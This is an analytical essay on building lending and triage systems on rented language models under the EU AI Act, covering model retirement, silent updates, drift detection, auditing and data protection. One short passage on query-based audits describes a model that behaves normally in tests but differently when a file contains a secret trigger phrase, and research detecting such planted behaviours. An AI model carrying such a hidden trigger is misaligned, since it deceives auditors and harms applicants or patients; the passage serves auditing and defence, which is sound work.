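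The rest of the Act is strong evidence against a general ban, because legislators are unlikely to have written rules for systems they meant to prohibit. Annex IV requires providers to explain how they used models trained by others. Parliament and Council expressly added models to Article 25(4), and Article 75 has a procedure for authorities that cannot get information about the model inside a high-risk system.

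A builder will struggle to comply with the Act if its contract gives it no fixed model version, no notice of changes and no answers about the data, however well its system performs in tests. Schnurr notes that a provider can in principle test the performance of its finished system independently, which covers much of what the Act requires on accuracy. But the results apply only to the version tested. If the model's maker can replace it without notice, the builder cannot show that the results still hold, and its technical documentation may describe a system that no longer exists.

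The remaining gaps matter little if the model only copies the monthly income from a payslip, which an officer can check, but they matter much more if it assesses the applicant. A lender that already has a readable scoring formula would need a good reason to hand the scoring to a model it cannot inspect.

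## What can be checked through an interface

A triage company that rents a language model can test its finished product freely, but it sees only what it sends to the model and what the model returns. It controls the prompts, the documents it retrieves for the model, the test cases and its own logs. It has no access to the weights or training data, and it often receives only a summary of the model's reasoning. The supplier decides when to change or withdraw the model.

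Buscemi and colleagues sort compliance checks by what they examine: the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. The triage company can examine the final product, for example by measuring its errors on 5,000 past patients or confirming that a nurse can override any result. It can also test part of the model's behaviour. If the model gives probabilities, the company can check whether about one in ten patients given a 10% risk of heart attack had one.

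The company depends on documents for information about the training data and the supplier's processes. Verma and colleagues point out that huge training datasets often represent local conditions poorly. The company could discover through testing that the model misreads Dutch emergency notes, but it could only guess that the cause was too little Dutch text in training.

### How long a rented model lasts

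Such test results apply to only one version of a model, and suppliers replace versions quickly. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications built on rented models, cites trackers that put a model's typical life at 6 to 12 months, compared with 18 to 24 months previously.

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division publish their model retirement terms or decisions online. Anthropic's are in *Model deprecations*, and Amazon's are in AWS's *Model lifecycle* and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. Google has separate terms for its developer interface and for Google Cloud, which serves larger businesses.

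| Supplier | Notice before retirement | How long models last | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for general models, 3 for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | 16 months for GPT-5 | They fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Usually at least a year | They fail |
| Google, developer interface | From none to about 4 weeks in recent cases | 9 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | A newer model often answers |
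| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | 12 to 16 months for several past models | They typically fail |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days | Normally 18 months | On standard plans a newer model answers, unless the customer has switched this off |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | At least 12 months for models launched before 7 September 2026 | They fail |

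The general notice periods do not always hold. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027, although neither model resembles OpenAI's examples of specialised variants. The shutdown date also depends on who hosts the model, since Microsoft had scheduled its copy of GPT-4.1 to retire in October 2026.

A provider that launches a lending system in January 2028 must keep its technical documentation until at least January 2038. If the system stayed in use for those ten years and each model lasted 18 months, it would use seven models. The documentation would describe all seven, but only the last would still be running. A four-year loan would outlast two of them. If the bank refused an applicant in a model's final week and she complained a month later, she might find that nobody could rerun her application on that model.

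*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen hosted models in a study were no longer available about ten weeks after the measurements ended. The researchers could no longer repeat the study, but they could reanalyse it because they had saved 293 raw outputs. A bank should likewise store the full output for each applicant, since it may soon have no other evidence of what the model did.

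Customers can sometimes keep an old model for longer. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after the shutdown date, and AWS mentions private arrangements between customers and model makers. Anthropic preserves the weights of retired models and hopes to make them available again, but this is of little use to a bank facing a complaint now. A bank that wants continued access should negotiate it before using the model for its first decision. On AWS, customers may lose access to a model scheduled for retirement if they don't use it for 15 days, so a bank that keeps one only for disputes should send it regular test requests.

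### When a newer model answers

When a request fails, the bank at least learns that the model is gone, but Google redirects some requests to another model instead. Since 8 October 2026, requests to its developer interface for Gemini 3.7 Flash have gone automatically to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash only eight weeks earlier. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, shows that requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December, and that requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December.

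This keeps software running, which most customers want, but it can make a lender's log wrong. Suppose the scoring system requests Gemini 2.5 Pro and writes that name into each record. From December, every new record would name a model that had not assessed the applicant, and an investigator would look up the wrong test reports. The system should therefore also log any model name returned with the response, and the lender should keep the supplier's announcements.

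Google's business customers have more time. In mid-November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model. Microsoft's customers can opt out of automatic upgrades, but their system then stops working on the model's retirement date. Opting out is usually safer for a triage or lending system, provided staff have a way to work without it.

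Builders are also losing access to some settings. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept a temperature setting, and Google declared its own temperature setting obsolete in July 2026. Companies can therefore no longer reduce random variation on these models by setting the temperature to zero.

### Changes under the same name

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), they also measured how often a single version's answers disagreed with each other, and reported rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. A builder needs a baseline like this to tell the effects of an update from random variation.

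Later studies also found large changes. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked for 18 months how well GPT models predicted an electrical property of materials. One model's error jumped within a single day in November 2024, after a change at the endpoint, the address where users send requests. A 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. In long conversations, harmful behaviour outweighed helpful behaviour in one test, and the reverse was true in the other. Both tests used a general model name, which OpenAI can point to an updated version.

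Builders can usually avoid that problem by requesting a dated version, which the supplier promises not to change. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that this may not be enough. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run eight times in May and eight times in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. The researchers checked that the procedure and model name were the same, and concluded that only an unannounced update could explain the difference. But the zeros could also mean that their software had stopped reading the model's answers properly.

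The second case is more convincing because only part of the behaviour changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose weights and configuration Anthropic says it does not update. Between June and August, one component of the model's bias halved while a related one stayed the same. In June the model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs. When the researchers tried to restore the June conditions, it reasoned every time. The weights may well have been identical, since a supplier can also alter a model's behaviour by changing the software that runs it.

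None of these experiments involved loans or patients, so they do not show how many decisions an update would change. They are still a good reason not to reuse test results from before an update. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested four families of open-weight models on 200 trustworthiness items, and scores changed by an average of 6 to 9 percentage points between successive releases.

### Testing whether it is still the same model

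*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) sets up the problem as a choice between two hypotheses:

H₀: θ₀ = θ₁  and  H₁: θ₀ ≠ θ₁

Here θ₀ is the model's parameters when the user first tested it, and θ₁ is its parameters now. The user can see neither and has to infer from the model's answers whether they differ. The aim is to minimise the probability of a false alarm plus the probability of missing a real change.

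More can be checked if the interface also returns log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each token. Two versions of a model might both write "refuse", one with a probability of 0.81 and the other with 0.74. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a test that compares these numbers over time and allows for their random fluctuations. The test detected changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning, at far lower cost than methods that compare texts. Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 suppliers, returned log probabilities.

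A dishonest supplier might substitute a cheaper model for the promised one in every tenth request. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that looks for responses that would be very improbable from the promised model. The test stayed within its limit for false alarms on all 26 endpoints that served the promised model. When 10% of requests were substituted, it detected this after a few hundred queries, which cost only cents. The user has to calculate the probabilities on their own machine, which requires a copy of the promised model. A bank can therefore use the test to check a company that hosts an open-weight model, but not the maker of a closed one.

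A bank can use these tests to detect that something has changed, but it needs its own cases to find out whether the change affects applicants. Suppose it runs the same 400 loan applications every week and compares the decisions with those of the original version. Suppose also that random variation alone changes 5% of the decisions, or about 20, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4. If the bank investigates whenever at least 34 decisions change, it will have few false alarms and will usually notice an update that raises the share of changed decisions to 10%.

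The bank would almost never notice an update that raised the rate from 5% to 6%, even though that update would change about 400 more decisions among 40,000 applications a year. The bank would need more than 4,000 test applications to have even a 50% chance of noticing it in a given week.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends requiring such checks before every update. If the new version fails the company's standards for safety or performance, a "compatibility gate" blocks it until someone reviews the results. This works only if the company can keep using the old version in the meantime, so a builder should not rely on an interface that reroutes its requests to a newer one.

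### What queries cannot show

An auditor can find some serious faults without access to the model's weights. If the auditor reruns 1,000 applications with only the applicant's sex changed, and far more decisions change than when the same applications are rerun unaltered, that is strong evidence of discrimination. It is much harder to show that a fault is absent. If 3,000 test cases produce no dangerous error, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, there would still be 40 errors in 40,000 applications.

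The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. A model could behave normally in every test but differently when a file contains a particular phrase. An auditor who does not know the phrase is unlikely to try it. In 2025, Zanbaghi and colleagues detected hidden behaviours from changes in a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, but those behaviours had been planted for the research.

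Queries seldom reveal the cause of a fault either. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that a closed service includes components besides the language model, and that the supplier can update those too. If a triage system starts rating chest pain as less urgent, the cause might be new weights, a new safety filter or an instruction that the supplier adds to every request. The triage company can withdraw the product without knowing the cause, but it cannot repair the fault or promise that the fault will not return.

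### Medical devices built on a language model

Language models are already part of regulated medical products. Prof. Valmed, a German tool that answers doctors' clinical questions using a language model and a collection of medical sources, received a CE mark as a class IIb device in 2025. But a hospital cannot learn from the CE mark alone which model a product runs on, who hosts it or when the supplier will retire it, so it should ask about all three before buying.

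The retirement terms are a serious problem for such products. A hospital may use a device for ten years, but the model inside it may be retired after 18 months. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before it retires a model, because an earlier choice might be out of date by then. The manufacturer has to test the new model and perhaps obtain the notified body's approval in that time.

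The manufacturer could try to include model replacements in the change plan that the notified body approves at the outset. The plan could set out tests that any new model must pass, such as finding at least as many drug interactions as the certified version. It could not name the model, because the supplier might not have built it yet. A notified body might reasonably accept a minor update on these terms but still demand a new assessment for a change such as Microsoft's move of customers from two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in March 2026.

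A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model can keep the certified version for the device's whole life and decide for itself when an improvement is worth the cost of another assessment.

### Sending loan files and patient records to a supplier

A request to a rented model may contain everything a lender or hospital knows about a person. Under the GDPR, the lender or hospital stays responsible for this data when a supplier processes it on their behalf. The GDPR also requires a contract that says what the supplier may do with the data, and a legal basis for any transfer outside the EU.

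Customers can often choose where processing takes place. Google Cloud, for example, offers Gemini 4 Neon through an EU endpoint but serves Meta's Muse models only through a global one. Microsoft's platform offers new models globally first and later in "data zones", which keep processing within a defined area. A hospital that insists on processing in Europe may therefore have to wait for the newest models, though the delay matters little for most clinical software.

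A buyer who knows where the data is located still needs to know who can read it and how long the supplier keeps it. The contract should specify whether the supplier stores requests, trains models on them or lets staff read them to look for abuse. Google Cloud's announcement of Gemini 4 Neon refers to special terms and a separate page on abuse monitoring, so buyers should not assume that one set of terms covers every model.

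Banks also should not assume that the supplier's logs can replace their own. Google Cloud offers customers request logs that record the model, region, delay and number of tokens, but not the text of the request or response. This is good for privacy, but it means the bank has to store the text needed to trace a decision.

The simplest protection is to send less data. A model can extract the income from Ms Peeters's payslip without her name, address or account number. Removing those details lowers the risk, though an unusual employer and job title could still identify her.

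### Four ways to assess one loan application

Suppose Ms Peeters's file contains an application form, three payslips, a letter from her employer and a credit bureau record. The bank could use a closed model to judge the whole file. It could use the closed model only to extract facts, such as her monthly income, and use an interpretable scoring model for the decision. It could run an open-weight model on its own machines. Or its staff could enter the facts into the scoring model without using a language model.

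| | Closed model decides | Closed model extracts, scoring model decides | Open-weight model decides | No language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing | Good for inputs and outputs, but the bank relies on the supplier for the version | Complete for the decision, as with a closed model for the extraction | Complete, if the bank keeps good logs | Complete |
| Replay | Approximate, until the model retires | Exact from the extracted facts | Exact, if the bank prepares for it | Exact |
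| Explanation | The model's stated reasons, and tests until it retires | The scoring formula | The model's stated reasons, and tests at any time | The scoring formula |
| Accuracy | The bank must prove it | That of the scoring model, less any extraction errors | The bank must prove it | That of the scoring model, less any typing errors |
| Sensitive data | The whole file goes to the supplier | Selected documents go to the supplier | Stays with the bank | Stays with the bank |

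The first design is the hardest to defend. If Ms Peeters complains after the model has been retired, the bank cannot test whether the stated reasons were true or calculate what would have happened without her missed payments. Better accuracy might justify this design, but the bank would have to show it on its own loans. The small language models in the credit tests described earlier did poorly. The leading models are far more capable and might find something useful in the employer's letter that a formula would miss, but Ms Peeters's writing style might also influence their output.

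With an open-weight model, the bank can save the weights, software and settings, and rerun the application years later. That makes the third design the best choice if a language model has to make the decision. The bank also has more time to experiment, for instance by rerunning her file without the missed payments or with a different employer, although this does not make the model understandable.

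The second design confines the language model to a task that people can check. The bank may be unable to repeat the extraction once the model is no longer available, but it can compare the stored result with the payslip. If the model misreads one fact in 200 and each file contains five, about 2.5% of files will have at least one mistake, or roughly 1,000 of 40,000 a year. The bank could catch many of these mistakes by asking applicants to confirm the extracted facts before it calculates a score.

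For an ordinary consumer loan, the fourth design may be enough, because the form and the credit bureau already supply most facts as numbers. A language model becomes more useful when applicants have irregular income recorded across dozens of invoices and bank statements, which staff would otherwise have to read by hand. Even then, the bank can use the model only to gather the numbers and make the decision with a formula it can keep.
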